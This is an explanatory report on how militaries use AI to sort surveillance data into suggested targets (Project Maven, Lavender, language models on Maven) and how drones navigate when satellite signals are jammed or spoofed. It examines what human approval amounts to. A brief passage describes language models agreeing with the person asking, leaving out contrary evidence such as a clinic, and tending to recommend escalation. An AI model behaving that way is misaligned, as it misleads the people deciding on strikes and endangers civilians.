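# AI that sorts military intelligence and navigates drones: what human supervision amounts to

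## What do these systems do, and where does a person decide?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance data, suggest targets, and steer drones when satellite signals or the radio link fail. Governments and manufacturers usually say that a person makes the decision to attack. In a simple case, a drone films a road, and software flags one vehicle in the video as a possible military truck. An analyst looks at the picture and agrees. A commander approves a strike, and a crew elsewhere fires a missile at the coordinates on its screen.

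The US Army rehearsed something very similar in North Carolina in the summer of 2020, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. The exercise used software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to surveillance imagery. The software scanned satellite pictures and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers examining the same pictures confirmed it, and the system then sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher. The soldiers' confirmation therefore came between two steps carried out by software.

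### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the military name for the process of finding a possible target, identifying it, approving it, striking it and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the latest public edition of American targeting doctrine, divides it into six phases. The commander sets objectives and priorities; staff study possible targets and rank them; planners work out which weapons or other means would have the desired effect; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the mission; and analysts assess what it achieved. In practice, the phases overlap and staffs often repeat one.

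The truck on the road would go through a faster version of this process. Doctrine separates deliberate targeting, for targets that planners already know about and have scheduled, from dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. NATO (2016) gives dynamic targeting its own sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. The drone's film and the software's flag are part of finding. Fixing means establishing where the vehicle is and what it is, and tracking means not losing it again. "Target", as a verb, covers choosing the weapon and approving the strike. Engaging means firing the missile, and afterwards someone has to study the result.

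Software now has some part in most of this. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) sort the uses by phase in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. AI has affected the setting of overall goals least. They consider useful support there more an aspiration than a fact, although wargaming software may influence commanders' aims indirectly. When staff draw up target lists, software reportedly nominates and ranks candidates. It may nominate a person because his pattern of life resembles that of people already under suspicion. One American company has advertised a chatbot that helps to choose a munition. During the mission, software can follow a target and alert operators when it reaches a given place, and after the strike it can help to estimate the damage. In the road example, besides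 flagging the vehicle, software may also have proposed the missile and estimated the harm to anyone nearby.

Militaries now use these systems in war, not only in exercises. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), places their main use before and after an attack, in planning, targeting and evaluation. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

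People decide at many of these points too, sometimes long before the truck appears. Blanchard and Bruun note that a decision to use force may originate in any phase up to the attack, and that both decision support and autonomous weapons can move choices about target types back to design and development. An engineer who chooses which kinds of vehicle the software will recognise affects what the analyst later sees.

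### Decision support, navigation and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers information, rankings or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. It can describe what is there, forecast what may happen, or recommend what to do, and many systems do only one of these. They do not have to use AI, and older ones ran on rules that programmers wrote by hand.

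Autonomous navigation means an aircraft works out its own position and follows a route without a pilot steering it. A surveillance drone can do this, for example by finding its way home after losing its satellite signal, without attacking anyone.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. A person decides in advance what kinds of target the weapon may attack, in what area and for how long, and the weapon then applies that general decision to a particular object. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, says that the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that detects radar transmitters and destroys them, was arguably already an autonomous weapon.

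Decision-support systems leave the decision to a person almost by definition. Wolf, in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, writes that the system may propose an action, or a person as a target, but a human operator makes the final decision. Blanchard and Bruun write that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it.

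Navigation is a simpler case, because knowing how to reach a place does not include choosing what to attack there. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that the White House ordered the Pentagon to update in June 2026, follows the same logic. It does not apply to unarmed aircraft, however autonomous, or to systems that are not weapons. It also allows semi-autonomous weapons to find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and home in on the target, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage.

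Real equipment does not fit neatly into these categories. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final targets on their screens. The drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal, and according to Just Security they could also identify and prioritise targets by onboard image recognition. Each drone thus combined navigation, a form of decision support and a warhead. Target lock, which keeps a drone heading for an object that its operator has marked even if the link fails, is similarly hard to classify. A machine's category depends a good deal on the orders under which a force operates it. One example from Just Security is the Altius,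 a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself but whose operator, according to the manufacturer, must make the final call on each target.

A person is "in the loop" when the system cannot use force until that person authorises it, and "on the loop" when the system can find and attack targets by itself while the person supervises and can step in to stop it. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, observes that a person on the loop may have only a time-limited veto.

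A June 2026 Bloomberg report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes an unpublished revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April. The revision describes current systems in which a human initiates actions and future systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts may be accurate, since the official was talking about the present. But under the future arrangement, an attack would go ahead unless the person monitoring intervened, rather than waiting for a person to initiate it.

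### How software shapes a decision that a person takes

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common view that these tools are mere aids. They argue that software that identifies and nominates targets can limit or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. This is consistent with Wolf's definition, because a person can make the final decision and still have very few options to choose from.

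In the truck example, the analyst starts by asking what is on the road. Once the system flags a vehicle, the analyst asks whether it is a military truck, which is a narrower question and comes with a suggested answer. The army bought the system to direct analysts' attention, but an analyst who is looking at the flagged vehicle gives less attention to the others.

The software's omissions may matter more than its bad suggestions, because they give an analyst nothing to reject. If the program doesn't flag a minibus behind the truck, the scene looks emptier than it is. Blanchard and Bruun warn that design choices as well as malfunctions may produce inaccurate information about civilians, which can lead users to misjudge the risk to them. Bode raises the related problem of context. A program can register that a dozen cars have stopped outside one house, but a person still has to know that they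 are there for a funeral.

The order of a list has a similar effect. Suppose the software lists forty vehicles and the staff have time to examine ten. If they start at the top, as they probably will, the ranking determines which thirty go unexamined that day, though nobody decided anything about those vehicles individually.

Blanchard and Bruun describe the hope that decision-support software will do the sifting and give people more room to think. Whether it does depends on how their command uses the hours saved. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes an August 2024 report on Maven, Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition*, which gives the ultimate goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. A commander who took them one at a time would have 3.6 seconds for each. A staff would share the load, and not every tactical decision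 is a strike, so that figure doesn't estimate how long anyone would look at a target, but it does show the pressure to decide faster. A slower process is not necessarily more careful, though. In the older method, according to the same report, people collected data, sought permission and matched munitions by hand, with many opportunities for error.

Navigation affects the decision mostly through the accuracy of the reported position. A drone works out a truck's position from its own, so if its estimate of its own position is 50 metres off, the truck's coordinates will be too, even if it measures the direction and distance to the truck perfectly. The effect of an error in the camera's angle grows with distance: at three kilometres, one degree shifts the point sideways by about 52 metres (3,000 × tan 1°). Software then turns the estimate into a mark on a map. Early in Maven, according to Trajectory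 Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the team paired its detection algorithm with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that assigns coordinates to an object and displays its location. Unless the designers show the margin of error, a mark that is 200 metres off looks as exact as one that is two metres off. A commander may therefore approve a strike on the house next door even when the analyst has correctly identified the truck.

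Time can also pass between the approval and the attack while the drones navigate to their target. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the original approval covers a search for each tank separately, and the person who gave it may no longer be in contact.

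### Relying on a machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when a writer stops rereading letters because the spelling checker is usually right. The bias can produce two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong advice, such as accepting the checker's suggestion to change an unusual surname to a common noun. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alert, such as sending a letter with "form" typed for "from" because the checker did not underline it. In the road example, striking a farmer's lorry because the software flagged it would be an error of commission, and overlooking the minibus because the software did not flag it would be an error of omission.

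Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault: rejecting a machine's output even though it is at least as reliable as the alternative. For example, someone who gets wet once after a weather app forecast sunshine might from then on trust a glance at the sky instead, even though the app is right more often. An analyst with this habit might discard a correct warning that civilians are present, so telling people to distrust the software is not much of a remedy.

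Neither fault can be detected just from how often a person agrees with the tool. If a tool is right 95 times in 100, it is sensible to accept most of its proposals, and the difficulty is catching the other five. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists automation bias among the reasons decision support can degrade the judgement on which compliance with the law depends. The ICRC holds that the people using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law, and accepts that well-designed tools may help to reduce civilian harm. Both positions assume that a person can notice when the output is wrong.

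Human approval is the step at which a person accepts or rejects a machine's suggestion, whether or not they checked it. Suppose two analysts each approve 95 suggestions out of 100. One checked the video every time for signs that the vehicle was civilian and found five mistakes. The other glanced at the box on the screen and declined five because the picture was too dark. Their figures in the log are the same, and an official could truthfully say of either that a human was in the loop. Bode warns that the human in the loop may be ornamental, giving the appearance of control without affecting the decision. The question for both software that sorts intelligence and drones that steer themselves is when human approval includes a real check.

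## How does software turn surveillance data into suggested targets?

The software takes in images and signals, detects objects in them, and matches reports that seem to concern the same object. It then scores each candidate, discards those below a threshold, ranks the rest and shows them on a screen. An early mistake often remains in the final list, where it looks like any other item.

Project Maven is the best-documented example, but much of what the public knows about its performance comes from one journalist, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg. Many other accounts draw on her book and interviews, so when several articles agree, they may all be relying on her.

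### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch, and some footage went unreviewed. Satellites pose the same problem on a larger scale. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Maven's announced aim was to find objects in drone video. But Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, writes that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, and his backers meant from the start to use it for targeting.

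*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that special operators in Somalia received the first version of the algorithms in 2017, found them useless and disconnected them. The operators later got some value from the algorithms with a contractor's help. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of the software's detections were wrong.

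Google supplied some of the early algorithms. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest, according to Newsmax, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Google's algorithms still supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work.

Early users saw Maven's detections inside whatever program they already used to watch drone video. Cukor wanted a single map that would show everything, and a prototype by Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the Maven Smart System. CSIS uses "Maven" for the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects, and "Maven Smart System" for the platform that displays their output alongside other data. Amazon and Microsoft have supplied algorithms, so if the system mistakes a tractor for a tank,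 one company may be responsible for the error and another for how it is displayed.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting in 2020, and NATO acquired a version in 2025. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense wrote that it would become a permanent programme with its own budget line. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) mentions comparable systems in other countries: Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments. These differ substantially, but all are decision-support systems used mostly for targeting.

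### Collecting the data

The platform takes in drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to assemble this material themselves, sometimes from printouts made at terminals in different places. Cukor estimates that they spent 97 per cent of their time assembling it and 3 per cent analysing it.

The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The number of connections may overstate how much useful information the system receives, because some feeds may be out of date and several may depend on the same satellite pass.

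Existing data can also be hard to use. Maven's team had access to several years of drone video but could not make it work with current systems, Manson told The Wire China. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found a similar obstacle in the related fields of ammunition supply and air sortie planning, where individual units keep much of the necessary information in their own slides and spreadsheets. Sometimes the obstacle is physical, as when a drop of sea spray interrupts an uncrewed boat's tracking of another vessel because the boat has only one camera.

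Old records are more dangerous than missing ones because people can mistake them for current information. A database may still list a building as a barracks after it has stopped being one. In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, US forces struck a school in a former military complex, according to media reports relayed by Newsmax. Whatever caused that strike, a recent picture of the roof would not necessarily have shown that the building had become a school.

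The enemy also has some control over the data. Its soldiers can hide a truck under netting, leave a radio transmitting from an empty position or put out a decoy. Accounts of the Army's 2020 exercise in North Carolina differ on whether the practice target was a decommissioned tank or an inflatable one. If it was inflatable, the exercise showed both that the software was useful and that a decoy could fool it.

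### Detecting objects in pictures

To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point. A detection model takes this grid and returns a list of boxes, each with a category, such as "truck", and a confidence score. Developers train the model on pictures in which people have already drawn and named the boxes. They measure how far the model's boxes differ from the human ones, slightly change the model's very large number of adjustable values to reduce the difference, and repeat the process many times. With video, the software runs the model on successive frames and links boxes that overlap or move consistently, so that the analyst can follow one truck from frame to frame.

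The model therefore depends on the people who drew the boxes. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images in frustration. Commercial firms did better, to varying degrees. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's work on imagery in 2023, now has a contract worth about $700 million for labelling alone. A consistent mistake by the labellers may do more harm than carelessness. If they mark every pickup with a metal frame on the back as a weapons carrier, the model will learn to do the same.

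A model also finds only the kinds of things its developers trained it to find. To find something that is merely unusual, somebody first has to establish what is normal in that place. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, called this difficulty humbling, as reported by Defense One (2025).

Unfamiliar terrain has caused Maven's worst published failures. Its developers trained the early models largely on video of deserts. When US forces tried them in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower, Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine in 2022, the models failed to recognise tanks, or much of anything in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. A model learns whatever distinguished the labelled objects in its training pictures, which may include the sand around them, whereas a person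 who has only seen tanks in a desert would probably still recognise one in snow.

The models in Ukraine also couldn't detect when a tank's turret had been blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage. If software still counts a wreck as a working tank, the wreck may return to the target list. The Americans collected new satellite images, including some of the Russian armour lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the models. Scores began to recover, but it took time, and delays are hardest for an army that relies on fast software to absorb in the first days of a war.

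Users can sometimes notice the decline. Probasco reports that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps saw performance drop as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. At times, operators switched off an algorithm when its accuracy fell. They could do this because they still had a way to judge the output, which is harder when the software searches areas that nobody else is watching.

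### How accurate is the detection?

The published figures come from very different conditions. A week after combat trials began, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine, which cites Defense One. Manson found that more than half of the early detections were wrong. These figures may both be true, because people use "accuracy" both for the share of objects the software finds and for the share of its detections that are correct. If a scene contains 100 vehicles and the software marks 80 of them, along with 120 rocks and sheds, it has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 60 per cent of its marks are wrong.

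In later tests, according to press accounts, analysts at the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, and Maven about 60 per cent. Such comparisons have been rare, and Manson says the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair, since software can search far more ground than any person and leave the checking to analysts. This is a reasonable defence of a search tool, provided that analysts do check what it finds.

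The most favourable claim comes from NGA, the agency responsible for the models. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists objectives that Maven has helped commanders with, including improving accuracy to "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking. NGA gives no figures, terrain or test conditions, and the claim may hold for ships in clear weather but not for lorries in a wood. The agency has launched a pilot scheme to assess and accredit such models, which could eventually provide a common test.

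None of these numbers measures Maven's accuracy in general. A commander would need the figure for the terrain, season, sensor and type of object at hand. Even that figure would measure only how well the software recognises objects, and a lorry it identifies correctly may belong to a farmer.

### Matching reports about the same object

Suppose a drone films a truck at noon, and ten minutes later a receiver picks up a military radio two kilometres away. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than six kilometres in ten minutes, so the radio could be in that truck or in any other vehicle within reach. Matching software compares the position, time and type of each report and joins those that are similar enough under a rule its designers choose. If the rule is too strict, one truck appears on the map as two, while a rule that is too loose may attach a soldier's radio to a farmer's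 lorry.

A wrong match is worse than an isolated wrong detection because it looks like confirmation. An analyst who sees a vehicle in both the video and the intercepts reasonably trusts the detection more. Two reports with the same origin can also look like confirmation. An informer's tip may enter one database directly and another through an intelligence summary, and a system that doesn't check for shared origins will count it twice.

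Real matches can be valuable, however. A drone may show a shed, radar may show vehicles entering it at night, and an intercept may show that somebody inside is directing artillery. CSIS describes how analysts can move between such sources on one map. This helps them compare evidence, but two reports shown on the map may still not be independent.

### Scores and the threshold

The software gives each candidate a score. For an object in a picture, the score may be the detection model's confidence. For a person, it may measure how closely their pattern of life resembles a suspect's, as Lavender's score reportedly does. A system can also combine several scores into one, and someone has to decide how to weight them.

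Items that score 0.9 may not be real nine times in ten. Developers can check this by collecting many items that scored about 0.9 and counting how many were correct. If only six in ten were, they can adjust the scale. But the adjustment is reliable only in conditions like those of the test, and a model that is overconfident in the desert may be even more overconfident in the snow.

The threshold is the score above which the system shows an item to its user. In an invented example, software examines 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are true targets. At a given threshold, it flags 90 per cent of the true targets and 2 per cent of everyone else. That gives 900 correct suggestions and 1,980 false positives, so only about 31 per cent of the 2,880 people flagged are true targets.

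Most people expect a better result from such numbers. The software makes few mistakes about any one person who is not a target, but there are 99 times as many of those people, so the few mistakes add up. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of true targets that the software flags, and *f* the share of others that it flags, then

share of the list that is right = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

or, here, 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198) = 0.3125.

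An official could describe the same software as 98 per cent accurate, since it classifies 97,920 of the 100,000 people correctly. But a program that never flagged anyone would score 99 per cent on this measure.

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for another. The other two rows of this table are also invented:

| Threshold | True targets flagged | Others flagged | Length of list | Share of list that is right | True targets missed |
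|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 700 (70%) | 495 (0.5%) | 1,195 | 59% | 300 |
| Middle | 900 (90%) | 1,980 (2%) | 2,880 | 31% | 100 |
| Low | 970 (97%) | 7,920 (8%) | 8,890 | 11% | 30 |

Raising the threshold from low to high removes 7,425 people who should not be on the list, but it also removes 270 true targets. No calculation can settle whether that is a good exchange, because it depends on what happens to people on the list and what the missed targets go on to do. A force that uses the list to decide where to point a camera can accept many false positives. If it uses the list to decide whom to attack, even the high threshold exposes 495 wrongly listed people to attack. A command can also get more targets by lowering the threshold, without improving the software.

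The base rate, the share of those examined who are true targets, matters as much as the threshold. With the middle setting, 92 per cent of the list would be right if the base rate were 20 per cent, but only about 4 per cent if it were 0.1 per cent. Searching a column of armour on a road is therefore much easier than searching a city for members of an armed group, even with equally good software, and success at the first is not a reason to expect success at the second.

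A second check can make the list much more accurate. Suppose another method with the same error rates examined the 2,880 names. It would keep 810 of the 900 true targets and only about 40 of the 1,980 others, so 95 per cent of the shorter list would be right. But this works only if the two methods err independently. If both rely on the same evidence, such as a taxi driver's frequent calls to members of the group, the second may confirm most of the first one's errors.

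The example also assumes that somebody knows who the true targets are, which is usually not the case in war. Investigators may later establish whether some of the people flaggued were targets, but someone killed in an attack after the software wrongly flagged them may remain in the records as a correctly identified target.

### Ranking and the screen

Software can then rank the candidates that pass the threshold, though not necessarily by how likely each one is to be real. A commander may want to see missile launchers first, or anything about to move, so a doubtful launcher can rank above a clearly identified truck. This is sensible as long as users don't assume that the highest-ranked candidates are the most likely to be real.

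The Maven Smart System also ranks ways of attacking. CSIS describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a detected object, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and then watches the effect on video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this process used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Each transfer also gave someone another look at the target, so a command that removes the transfers needs another way to provide that look.

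On live video, a yellow box marks a potential target. According to Probasco, the platform adapts its display to the user's role and clearance, which lets allies work on the same system without sharing every secret. As a result, one person may approve a target after seeing the original intercept, while another does so after seeing only that an intercept exists. A person could usefully check a target only if the screen also showed when each piece of information was collected, where it came from and any evidence against it.

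The interface lets people correct the labels that the models produce, but in practice they may just approve them. An officer told Manson of agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) adds that he was an artillery targeter who had started out sceptical, and that he had little visibility into why the machine had flagged each item. NGA wants analysts to give its models more feedback, but if developers treated unchecked approvals as correct labels, they would be training the models on the models' own mistakes.

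### What language models add

A large language model is software trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and write summaries. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to classified networks. Claude has since handled the language functions of the Maven Smart System. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

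In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview, Manson explains that language models speed up the work around targets rather than finding them through computer vision. An officer might type "Which artillery units have moved north since Tuesday?" instead of setting filters on a map. One tool in the platform answers questions about documents that users upload, and another provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information. A former technology chief of Maven at NGA told Manson that a language model can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts develop possible courses of action. Palantir showed a notional version in 2023, in which an analyst asked about battlefield conditions, received suggested plans and advanced them on the same screen.

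Language models make errors of their own. They can hallucinate, which means they produce a statement that sounds right but has no basis in the data. A model asked which unit owns a truck may name a unit that is often in the area. A summary of twelve reports may also leave out the one that mentions children at the site. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the picture underneath it, but checking a summary requires going back to the reports, which takes the time the summary was meant to save.

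Models also tend to agree with the person asking. If asked "Why is this building a command post?", a model may list reasons and leave out the clinic on the ground floor, which it would have mentioned if asked "What is this building used for?" Manson also mentions bias, and research that found models tend to recommend escalation, which would matter most when they draft possible actions. The studies she cites here are general, not tests of Maven. Developers can have a model check its answer before displaying it, but she says it is unclear how far such safeguards are in place, and the same model may repeat its mistake. GZERO Media reports that the US military knows of these weaknesses and does not yet have sufficient fixes for any of them. Replacing Claude with another model won't remove the problem, and any earlier tests will be less informative about how the new system performs.

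### How much do these systems produce?

The best-known claim about Maven comes from Probasco's 2024 report. She concluded that, with Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and observed one development exercise. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco credit the analysis to their own centre at Georgetown University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and date the achievement to 2022. CSIS links it to exercises in 2023 and 2024.

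The saving may be real and large, but the comparison is between a war and a series of exercises. It also counts the support staff for one cell but not for the 20-person cell. At least 21 companies supported those 20 people, some with engineers working next to the soldiers, and many other people labelled pictures and maintained the data. The claim is about efficiency, and Probasco's report does not compare how often the two cells chose the wrong target.

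The daily figures are less well supported. An NGA official, whom Manson does not name, told her that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000. CSIS reports the second increase as a fivefold gain in targeting speed, while GZERO Media writes of targets that the system could "process". Strike capacity, targeting speed and the number of targets processed are different measures, since a force can process a target and reject it. In Manson's wording, the official was describing a capacity. Nobody has published the measurement behind the 5,000 figure, or how many of those targets would be correctly identified.

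Actual use has been lower than the claimed capacity. On its busiest day supporting Ukraine, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help identify 267 possible targets, according to Kraus, and left the Ukrainians to decide which to strike. The first day of the war in Iran came closer, with 1,000 or more targets, but Manson, interviewed by Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, cautioned that AI may not be the reason. The number also depends on aircraft, munitions and target lists drawn up before the war. Newsmax reports a CSIS estimate that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

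Whitworth said in 2025 that one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). He did not say in those remarks whether its choices had become more or less accurate. Accuracy matters more as the volume grows, because even if 95 per cent of 5,000 suggestions a day were right, 250 would be wrong.

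## How does a drone find its way without satellite signals?

A drone that has lost satellite signals estimates its position from its motion sensors and corrects the estimate by comparing the ground below with stored maps. Both steps introduce errors, which affect the drone's route and the coordinates it attaches to whatever its camera records.

### Jamming and spoofing

In satellite navigation systems such as the American GPS, satellites about 20,000 kilometres up broadcast precise time signals, and a receiver calculates its position from how long the signals from several satellites took to arrive. The signals are very faint when they arrive, so a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. Jamming drowns them out with noise, while spoofing replaces them with imitations that make the receiver calculate a false position.

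Jamming is easier for a drone's supervisor to notice than spoofing. A jammed receiver cannot fix its location at all, as WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) explains, so the operator normally sees a fault. A spoofed receiver still shows a position, often with a small margin of error. It calculates that margin largely from how well the signals agree with one another, and a competent forger makes them agree. The screen therefore looks normal, and an operator who flies on because no warning has appeared is making an error of omission, though a very understandable one.

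Russian forces have jammed and spoofed GPS continuously across Ukraine since 2022, according to the Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS*, a paper that urges the United States to buy alternatives. It cites Ukrainian assessments from 2024 that the interference had made American guided shells and glide bombs perform worse. In March 2026 Iranian forces disrupted satellite navigation for more than 1,000 commercial ships in a single day. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian firm, KrattWorks, that sent reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2022. The firm expected to have six months before it needed to rethink them, but they were obsolete in three, and it has since turned to navigation by camera.

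### Drones led off course

An autopilot steers to remove any difference between the planned position and the calculated one. If false signals place a drone five kilometres east of its true position, the autopilot turns west until the calculated position matches the plan, and the drone flies five kilometres west of its planned line. On a flight north from Ukraine to Russia's Baltic ports, that error would move the drone towards the NATO countries to the west.

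In 2026 many Ukrainian drones ended up in the Baltic states and Finland. On the night of 23 March one came down in south-eastern Lithuania after crossing Belarus. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that two nights later a drone exploded in eastern Latvia and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking at the time. Several more crashed in Finland that month. In May a drone came down at an oil depot in Latvia. This set off a quarrel in the governing coalition that ended in the prime minister's resignation, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). On 19 May a NATO jet shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia. The Estonian military said this happened during heavy Russian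 spoofing and jamming, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026).

In August NATO fighters shot down a drone over Latvia, whose military again blamed Russian electronic warfare (LBC, *Nato jets scrambled as alliance forced to shoot down 'Russian suicide drone'*). Despite the headline, the drone was probably Ukrainian. At least four more drones strayed into the Baltic states during one night in November (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

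Whether Russia does this on purpose is disputed. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, reports a Ukrainian official's claim that Russian spoofing diverts the drones onto Baltic countries, and Lithuania's foreign minister has called the redirection deliberate. But in March Western officials described the incidents as accidents, and Military Times considered it unclear whether Russia was steering the drones or merely protecting its own ports. Port protection needs fewer assumptions, because the defenders of Ust-Luga only want drones to miss, and a drone that misses by 50 kilometres may well land in Estonia. Ukraine has to apologise each time, so it has an obvious reason to prefer the claim that Russia is steering them. Still, a capable spoofer can push a drone in a chosen direction, so that claim isn't far-fetched.

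It is also hard to tell from a wreck what kind of interference, if any, was responsible. Some of the targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory, and Military Times notes that such long flights magnify small navigational errors. A drone that has only lost its signal and is flying by its own sensors will also go off course.

### Inertial navigation and its drift

Inertial navigation estimates position by tracking movement from a known starting point. Accelerometers measure changes in speed and gyroscopes measure turning. A computer adds up the turns to get the direction, the accelerations to get the speed, and the speeds to get the distance travelled. A jammer cannot interfere, because the sensors receive no signals from outside. Practically every drone and missile has some version of inertial navigation.

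Unfortunately, the computer adds up the errors as well. Suppose an accelerometer always reads too high by a small amount *b*, known as its bias. After *t* seconds the calculated speed is wrong by *bt*, and

position error = ½ × *b* × *t*²

The position error caused by an accelerometer bias grows with the square of the flying time. A bias of 0.0098 m/s², a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, produces an error of ½ × 0.0098 × 60², or about 18 metres, after one minute. After ten minutes the error is ½ × 0.0098 × 600², or about 1.8 kilometres.

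A drifting gyroscope can make the position error grow even faster. As the drift builds up, the computer's calculated "down" tilts further from the true one, and the computer counts a growing part of gravity as sideways acceleration. The position error is then roughly one-sixth of gravity times the drift rate times *t*³. With a drift of one degree an hour, that is less than two metres after one minute but about 1.7 kilometres after ten. Both formulas are simplified and hold for minutes rather than hours, but they show why a drone cannot rely on these sensors alone for long.

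Better sensors drift less, and an airliner's are far more stable than a small drone's, but nobody wants to put them in an aircraft meant to fly once. Checking the gyroscopes against the Earth's magnetic field also slows the drift, but doesn't end it. Russian engineers now do this in the Geran-4, a jet-powered strike drone, according to Defence24's *Geran-4 drone upgraded. Chinese engine removed*. Software can estimate the probable size of the error from the known quality of the sensors, but it can't work out the error's direction without an outside reference.

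### Using a camera to correct the drift

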